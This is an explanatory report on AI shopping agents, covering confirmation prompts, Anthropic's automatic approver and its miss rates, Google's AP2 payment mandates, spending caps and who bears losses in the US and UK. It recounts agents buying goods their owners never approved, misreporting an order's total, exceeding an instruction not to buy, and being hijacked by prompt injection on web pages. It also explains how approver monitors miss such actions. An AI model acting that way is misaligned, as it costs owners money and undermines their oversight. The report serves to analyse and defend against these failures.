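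Shoppers may judge confirmation prompts better than these developers, because a command can be hard to understand but anyone can tell whether they want four cartons of eggs. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably rejected over preferences rather than safety, but the higher rate shows that people don't approve everything automatically. A proposed purchase is like a plan in that the owner knows what they want. Still, Anthropic's figures cover only coding, and Smith's eggs are a single case, so neither is enough to tell how often shoppers miss an agent's mistakes.

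Sandboxing can reduce the number of prompts because the agent works freely inside the boundary, and the software prompts the user only when the agent tries to cross it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use of Claude Code. At that rate, a session with 50 prompts would have eight.

A sandbox can't replace the confirmation prompt for a purchase, but it can remove the need for prompts about opening files and running programs. This helps an owner who would notice a strange order if it were the only prompt that day.

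Even an attentive owner can approve something harmful if they can't see what the agent has read. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of proprietary agents in 2025 and criticises the developers' heavy reliance on user review. One team had treated a user's request for help as consent to "any and all actions" by the agent, although the material the user saw could conceal instructions from an attacker.

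### Automatic approvers

If people approve nearly everything, developers can let a second model make most of the decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this works in a coding agent:

1. Fixed rules allow actions with little potential for harm, such as reading a file.
2. A fast model check examines the remaining actions and blocks anything that looks doubtful. On its own, it would stop 8.5% of harmless actions.
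3. A slower check reconsiders the actions that the fast one flagged. This reduces false alarms to 0.4%.
4. If the approver still objects, the agent has to find another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

The approver sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's comments or tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade the approver that an action is safe, and text from a hostile web page can't reach the approver directly.

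Anthropic tested the approver on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the approver missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something in the conversation as consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change isn't consent to overwrite the project's history.

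This kind of approver looks well suited to blocking unrequested purchases. Anthropic instructs it to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order, and to treat the agent's own choices as unauthorised until the user approves them. By the same logic, a request to find cheap eggs or suggest a swimsuit doesn't authorise a payment.

The approver is less suited to catching a wrong price. The price appears on the shop's page, which the agent receives as a tool result, and the approver doesn't receive tool results. If the agent's next action is a click on "Place order", the approver may have the user's request for eggs but not their price of $31.43. Giving it the page would solve this but also expose it to any hostile text there.

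The approver's miss rate varies widely with the test. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which the miss rate was 81%.

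The figure was 81% partly because many of the risky changes were file edits, which Claude Code allowed without consulting the approver. For a shopping agent, the equivalent mistake would be to classify "Place order" as an ordinary click. The approver, however good, would then never review the purchase.

Evidence from normal use favours the automatic approver, though less clearly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A model graded the harm, so its errors could have affected both figures.

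Automatic approval is now used outside coding. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a browser extension in which the approver checks whether each action matches the user's request. With this check and the company's other safeguards, prompt injections never succeeded against Claude Opus 5 and succeeded 0.3% of the time against Claude Fable 5. These results are encouraging about prompt injection, but they don't measure the agent's own errors, such as ordering a swimsuit because it misunderstood its owner.

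### Designing a confirmation step that works

The purchase of Fowler's eggs shows why software outside the model has to trigger the confirmation. That software should hold any request that places an order until the owner approves it, whether or not the model asks for confirmation. ceLLMate, the browser extension that checks requests to websites, can recognise an order if the shop has described what its requests do. The shop could also enforce the owner's rule at checkout, as in a proposal described by Fortune (2026).

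The agent should not need confirmation for actions that cost nothing and are easy to undo, such as searching for eggs, opening a product page or filling a cart. It should need confirmation to place an order, because the owner may be unable to cancel it before the shop sends the goods. A household that orders groceries twice a week would see about 100 purchase prompts a year, whereas a developer may see that many permission prompts in a day.

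Showing users fewer confirmation prompts helps, but probably not enough. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers let about five out of six dangerous commands through. A prompt also has to make mistakes easy to see, and whether it does depends on where its contents come from.

Even if Operator had followed OpenAI's rule and asked Fowler for approval, a request written by the model might well have given the same incorrect total, $19.68, that it reported afterwards. If Fowler had approved the purchase, the shop would have charged him $11.75 more than that. Operator made a similar error in another of Fowler's tests, when it misread a $13 reduction in his monthly internet bill as a plan that cost $13 a month.

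Software should therefore take the details from the order that the shop is about to process and show them to the user without passing them through the model. Copying them from the visible page may not be reliable enough, because Fowler suspected that Instacart's checkout screen had hidden some fees. The approval should apply only to that exact order, so the software should ask again if the price or quantity changes before payment.

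| Detail displayed by software | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Item and quantity | 72 eggs that nobody requested |
| Total, including fees and tip | A charge of $31.43 that the agent reports as $19.68 |
| Source of the money | A forgotten card or the credit from a refund |
| Recipient and delivery address | A gift card for a stranger added to a grocery order |

Smith's order suggests that showing accurate details may not be enough. Shopping carts normally list every item and quantity, and he checked out anyway. People who fill their own cart remember choosing most of what is in it, but someone reviewing an agent's cart has to compare it with what they wanted, which is tedious when 39 of 40 items are right.

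A better confirmation prompt would list unusual items first. Ordinary software could compare the cart with previous orders and highlight a new product or a larger quantity than usual. If Smith normally bought one carton, the other three would stand out. Comparing the cart with his photographed list would be more direct, but a model would have to read the photo, and it could make the same mistake as the agent. An independent second reading might still find that the list didn't mention eggs.

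The software should probably also limit its highlighting to a few items, chosen by price and by how far they depart from the owner's habits. If a shop changes its packaging and the software marks half the cart as new, the owner will soon ignore the marks.

### Confirmation rules in Claude and ChatGPT

Claude in Chrome has the stricter rule for purchases. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes: Claude asks before each action, lets the automatic approver decide, or acts without either check. Automatic approval is the default in the side panel that runs Claude Cowork.

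In every mode, Claude needs explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information into a website or to grant another app access to an account, the kind of request that agents in Hossen's experiment approved by themselves. It may never make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete messages, even if the user has allowed every action on a site.

The reliability of these bans depends on what enforces them. Software could block every checkout request it recognises. But the same list forbids Claude to follow instructions in emails or web pages, and no simple software rule can identify all such instructions. At least part of the list must therefore depend on a model's judgment.

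Anthropic also advises users to watch the agent closely when a task involves money or messages sent in their name, or to consider approving each action manually. But in its own experiment, manual approval caught far fewer dangerous commands than the automatic approver did. The advice makes sense for someone who reads each request, but switching to manual mode doesn't make people do that.

OpenAI lets ChatGPT agent, which came after Operator, buy things, but the agent asks the user first. OpenAI listed confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* cites checking out a shopping cart as an example of a task that needed the user's input. OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse bank transfers, according to AARP, the American association for older people.

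ChatGPT Work replaced that agent on 9 July 2026, according to the software vendor Spur. It uses a browser in the cloud, pauses when the user needs to sign in, and asks before making bookings or payments. Asking for approval is more convenient than Claude's ban, because the user can approve an order without opening the shop. It is also riskier if the model still decides when to ask, as it apparently did in Operator.

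A ban like Claude's, if it held, would have prevented the orders that Fowler and Benning never approved. It would not have prevented Smith's purchase of 72 eggs, because an agent that is allowed to fill a cart but not pay for it leaves the checkout to its owner, and Smith completed that step.

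## The Agent Payments Protocol, spending limits and who pays

A shop usually can't tell whether a customer approved an order or an agent placed it without permission. When Operator bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler, the order came from his logged-in account, as it would have if he had clicked the button himself. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give shops and payment companies evidence of what the customer approved. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal.

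The protocol is built on mandates, digitally signed records of what a user authorised an agent to buy. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and it stops matching if anyone alters the record. The first version had three kinds of mandate. The later specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two:

- The checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy these goods on these terms.
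- The payment mandate shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for that order.

The specification assumes that a language model runs the shopping agent and that the agent is therefore "a potential attacker". All checks must run in ordinary, deterministic code. The screen on which the user gives approval, called the trusted surface, must not use a language model either.

### One order with the owner present

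Suppose an owner asks an agent to order $24 of groceries and keeps their phone at hand to approve the order.

1. The agent fills a basket. The grocer sends back the final order, including prices, signed with the grocer's key.
2. The agent prepares both mandates. Each contains a hash of the signed order, a short code that would change if anyone changed the order.
3. The trusted surface displays the order, and the owner signs both mandates.
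4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks the mandate and returns a payment credential.
5. The agent passes the credential and the checkout mandate to the grocer, which checks that the order is the one it created. The grocer's payment processor checks that the credential is valid for this order and takes the payment.
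6. The grocer and the processor issue receipts, which the agent keeps with the mandates.

This would prevent an error like Operator's wrong total, because the owner would be approving an order that the shop had priced and signed. If a hostile page got the agent to add a gift card after the owner had signed, the new order would not match the hash, and the grocer would reject it. The owner can still approve a wrong order without noticing, as Matt Smith apparently did with his 72 eggs.

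### The same order with the owner absent

Some purchases have to happen while the owner is doing something else. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* describes an Amazon tool that tracks a product's price and buys the product when the price falls far enough. But only one in ten consumers would let an agent complete a purchase on its own, according to Mastercard's *Encoding trust & control in the agentic world*.

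For such purchases, the owner signs "open" AP2 mandates in advance, which contain limits instead of a finished order. Eco, a payments company, gives permitted shops and acceptable items as examples of these limits. The owner in the grocery example might permit one grocer, the items on last week's list and a total of up to $30. The open mandates also name the agent's key, so another program can't use them. The specification recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows.

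Once the basket is ready, the agent signs the final, "closed" mandates with its own key. The grocer and the credential provider then check the order and the payment against the owner's limits.

| Record | Signed by, owner present | Signed by, owner absent | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final order with prices | Grocer | Grocer | Grocer, against the hash in the mandate |
| Open mandates with limits | Not needed | Owner | Grocer and credential provider |
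| Closed checkout mandate | Owner | Agent | Grocer |
| Closed payment mandate | Owner | Agent | Credential provider and, where involved, the card network |

This protects the owner more when the limits are narrow. If the open mandate lists the permitted items, the grocer will reject a gift card that an attacker has added to the basket. If it specifies only the grocer and the $30 maximum, a $25 gift card will pass every check.

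The specification also forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected. Without this rule, an agent could use one $30 approval to place ten orders. But the rule relies on the agent to follow it, and the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. The credential provider sees every payment mandate, so it is better placed to enforce the rule.

The owner's signature also has a weakness. The specification lets a verifier either check the user's own credential or rely on a list of trusted agent providers. If the verifier relies on the list, evidence of the owner's approval is presumably only as reliable as the provider's software.

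### What the records leave open

Aashis Luitel describes a harder case in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), an article from The Conversation published in Fortune. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

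Luitel traces the problem to standing authorisation. The user may have given the agent access to the shop weeks earlier, and that access still works today, when the user has only asked the agent to search and the shop doesn't know it. Luitel therefore wants the agent's requests to include the limits of each task, so that every company involved can check them before acting.

A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require many agents to record their actions in real time. It would also have the standards agency NIST identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. Luitel objects that the bill would not expressly require evidence linking the different companies' records.

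A shop that requires mandates would have to refuse the order for the shirt in the example, because the user never signed a mandate for it. For such a shop, the article's headline description of Google's records as "no help when it buys something you didn't approve" is too harsh. The criticism is fair where an agent can still log in to an ordinary shop and pay with a stored card, because AP2 can't protect purchases made outside it.

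A more serious gap is in how the owner's request becomes a mandate. The specification does not define how the shopping agent should interpret the request before writing the mandate's contents. If the agent misreads a shopping list and the owner signs for four cartons of eggs, every signature will still be valid and every check will pass.

A mandate is evidence of what the user signed, which may differ from what they intended. PayPal, one of Google's partners, argues that mandates tie each transaction to verifiable evidence of the user's intent. But a user who overlooked a mistake may find it harder to contest the charge, because the shop can now produce a signed approval.

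AP2 also does not determine who bears the loss. The specification explains how to verify the mandates and receipts in a dispute, but leaves it to others to resolve the dispute. Once verified, the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw.

### Limits that do not depend on the model

An owner can limit an agent's spending without a new protocol. The card issuer approves or declines each charge, and it can apply fixed rules without knowing that an agent is involved. Neither the agent nor a hostile web page can override those rules.

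A single-use card number works for only one payment, so an agent can't pay twice when a checkout page stalls, and a thief who copies the number after the payment can't use it. It doesn't check whether the payment is right, so it also needs a maximum amount. Other virtual cards can be used repeatedly, but only at one shop or only up to a set amount per day or month.

The card networks are adding tokens for agents. A token replaces the card number and works only under set conditions. Phones already use tokens for contactless payments. American Banker reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay uses tokens to tie an agent to a cardholder, while Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets shops verify an agent through digital signatures. Visa has also agreed with OpenAI to support tokenised payments inside OpenAI's models, according to *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* (Pizzolato, 2026).

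A token identifies the agent and hides the real card number from it, but a correctly identified agent can still order the wrong thing. The spending rules attached to the token do more to limit the damage from a wrong order. KSL reports that Visa is building spending limits and approval controls into its agent payments.

These systems are still changing. In September 2026, EMVCo, the standards body for card payments, asked for comments on a draft framework for agents. Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) notes that the draft is not yet a set of rules.

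### A $30 daily cap at one grocer

Suppose the owner of the grocery agent gives it a virtual card that works only at one grocer and only up to $30 a day. The agent has no other means of payment. If the issuer applies the cap to every charge, the largest possible loss is

L = $30 × d

where d is the number of calendar days on which the agent can spend before the owner blocks the card. An owner who gets a notification for each charge and reacts the same day can lose $30. One who checks the account once a week can lose $210, and one who waits for a 30-day statement can lose $900. A cap that resets at midnight also allows $60 within a few minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. Adding a monthly cap of $120 would limit the damage for owners who rarely check.

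| What the agent tries to buy | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A $200 phone from a shop named in a hostile email | Declined | Wrong shop |
| A $100 gift card from the grocer, for a stranger | Declined | Above the cap |
| A $25 gift card from the grocer, for a stranger | Approved | Right shop, below the cap |
| $28 of eggs that nobody requested | Approved | Right shop, below the cap |
| $34 of groceries that the owner does want | Declined | Above the cap |

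The cap blocks the two larger frauds even if the attacker has completely fooled the model. The issuer can't tell the eggs from a normal order, because it usually sees the shop and the amount but not the items. A mandate that lists the permitted items could stop the eggs and the small gift card, so the two controls work well together.

A $30 cap would also have blocked Fowler's egg order, but only because fees took the total $1.43 over the limit, and only if the grocery service had no other card on file for him. The cap applies to the card rather than to the agent, so an owner has to remove any other cards and store credit from the account the agent uses.

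Tight spending caps work better for groceries than for most of what people now buy through agents. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) cites Meta's figures that shopping was the most common use of Muse and that purchases averaged over $200. An owner who raises the cap to $250 to allow for such purchases could lose $250 a day. It would be better to keep the everyday card at $30 and create a single-use card number for each large purchase.

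A spending cap also doesn't restrict the terms of a purchase. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out that someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes within it. A non-refundable ticket on the wrong date may fall well within that budget. The article describes an open standard that records the terms an agent accepts and stops higher-risk choices until a person approves them.

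In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent reportedly transferred about $450,000 in cryptocurrency from a wallet with no spending cap. An ordinary crypto wallet has no card issuer that can decline a payment, and usually only the recipient can send the money back. If the wallet had held only $100, the agent could not have lost more than that, whatever caused the transfer.

The same approach works with a bank account. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* passes on advice to give the agent a separate checking account with a limited balance. The owner should also switch off overdrafts and automatic top-ups, since either would let the agent spend more than the owner set aside.

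### The six banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, six banks (NatWest, Bank of America, Capital One, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank) published a joint report on shopping agents. They said customers were enthusiastic about the technology, but that it was developing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the report as saying, "Consumers are unclear if AI will act in their interests."

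According to the banks, customers worry that an agent will buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to a scam, and they don't know who would help them afterwards. The report also names two payment risks. An agent may ask for card details and type them into websites, or it may steer its user towards a payment method with weaker protection. The second risk is easy to miss, because the agent can buy the right product at the right price and still leave the buyer unable to dispute the charge.

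The banks want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction, explain more clearly how agents make decisions, and protect customers' data. They want customers and shops to be free to choose between services, and different systems to work together. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that the banks also want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority they granted, and what happened before and after payment.

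Banks have an interest here because they handle disputes and don't want to refund every mistaken order. But the audit record would help customers too, since it would include the original request, which the shop's records lacked in Luitel's shirt example.

Some banks have since set stricter limits. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that in October, four of the largest US banks decided that outside agents could see customers' accounts but not move money on their own. This is a strong protection against unwanted transfers, but as Shane Mac's audit showed, it doesn't protect the customer's privacy.

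### Who pays in the United States

Two main federal laws limit what a customer can lose through an unauthorised payment. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and transfers from bank accounts, and the Truth in Lending Act covers credit cards. For credit cards, the limit is $50. For debit cards and bank accounts, it is $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of discovering the loss, and generally $500 after that. A customer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement showing it can lose everything taken after those 60 days.

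These limits probably don't help when an agent makes a mistake. If a customer gives someone the means of access, the transfer act doesn't treat that person's payments as unauthorised unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting them. Under the credit card rules, use of a card is unauthorised only if the user lacked even apparent authority. Lawmakers had people in mind, such as a relative who borrows a card and spends too much. An agent isn't a legal person, but the same reasoning easily applies to an agent that misreads a list.

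Banks appear to read the law this way. Aaron Painter, head of the identity verification company Nametag, told Kiplinger that once customers allow an agent to act for them, banks hold those customers responsible for its purchases.

A hijacked agent is a harder case. If a hostile page gets an agent to send money to a criminal, the owner can argue that they gave access only to the agent. The official commentary on the transfer rules partly supports this, because it treats a payment as unauthorised if someone obtained the means of access through fraud. The bank can reply that the criminal never had the login and that the owner had authorised the agent that made the payment.

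The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, lists how both acts apply to agents' transactions as one of the potential gaps in the law. Its members would bear many of the losses if courts accepted the owner's argument.

Some banks have tried to answer the question in their contracts. *The first agent payment was a pizza* (Neely, 2026) reports that Citi's terms now hold customers responsible for losses if they give an outside agent access to their account, even if they are hacked. Wells Fargo holds customers liable for everything their agent does until they notify the bank.

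Wells Fargo's rule closely resembles the exception in the transfer act. Citi's goes further and may not always hold, because a contract can't take away rights the act grants. If a court decided that a hijacked agent's transfer was unauthorised, the legal limit on the customer's loss would apply despite the contract. If not, the customer would probably have to pay. An owner who suspects a hijacking should disconnect the agent and tell the bank at once.

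In American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*, Gebb of American Express says the company will cover errors involving the AI agent, which makes it an exception among card companies. This promise seems to apply to purchases made through the company's own system for agents, which also supports rules such as buying a product only if it costs less than $300. An owner would need to read the terms to know whether the promise also covers an agent like OpenClaw, which can type a card number directly into a website.

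### Who pays in the United Kingdom

UK law also starts from consent. A bank must normally refund a payment that its customer didn't authorise, although the customer may have to bear the first £35, or the whole loss if they were grossly negligent. It is less clear whether an owner who gives an agent general access has consented to each later payment. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* calls liability an unresolved question. According to its timetable, the Treasury will respond to a consultation on payment rules, including agents' payments, in the last quarter of 2026, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator, will publish policy statements in 2027 and 2028.

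The UK also makes banks reimburse many customers tricked by criminals into sending a bank transfer, with the sending and receiving institutions each paying half. Lawmakers designed this rule for deceived people, and it isn't clear that it covers payments made by an agent that has been tricked. According to a legal analysis cited in Emerging Payments Association Asia's *Asia Pacific's Payments Industry Moves to Write Global Rulebook* (2026), a similar rule for agents could expose payment companies to significant losses because agents can authorise payments so quickly.

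The buyer's protection also depends on the payment method. A bank payment generally doesn't give the buyer the card networks' procedure for disputing a charge, which is the sort of weaker protection that the six banks warned about. In a recent trial supervised by the FCA, an agent bought nine mini pizzas from Papa Johns by bank payment. Neely reports that this was the first UK purchase of its kind, and that the agent belonged to Papa Johns rather than to the customer. A seller has little reason to have its agent steer customers away from bank payments.

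For a simple mistake, the right to return goods may be more useful than payment law. UK customers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery, whoever was at fault. An unwanted swimsuit would normally qualify, but eggs would not, because the rule excludes food that spoils quickly. US federal law has no general equivalent for online orders, so the buyer depends on the shop's returns policy.

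### Proving that an agent was hijacked

GLEIF (2026), a foundation that oversees identification codes for companies, argues that existing law is enough to determine who is responsible, but that practical proof that a user delegated authority to an agent is missing. GLEIF works on identity systems, so it has a stake in this conclusion, but it seems right about agents that make mistakes. If an owner permitted a grocery order of up to $30 and the agent placed one for $80, a signed mandate would show that the agent had exceeded its authority.

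Proof of authority helps much less after a hijacking. Suppose an owner signs an open mandate to spend up to $30 at one grocer, and the agent buys a $25 gift card there. The agent may have misunderstood the owner or obeyed a stranger's email. The mandates, payment and receipts would be the same in both cases, because an attacker would be using authority the owner had granted.

Telling the two apart would require a record of what the model read before it placed the order. The company that runs the agent usually holds that record. An owner who runs OpenClaw at home may have it on their own computer, but a bank has less reason to trust a record kept there.
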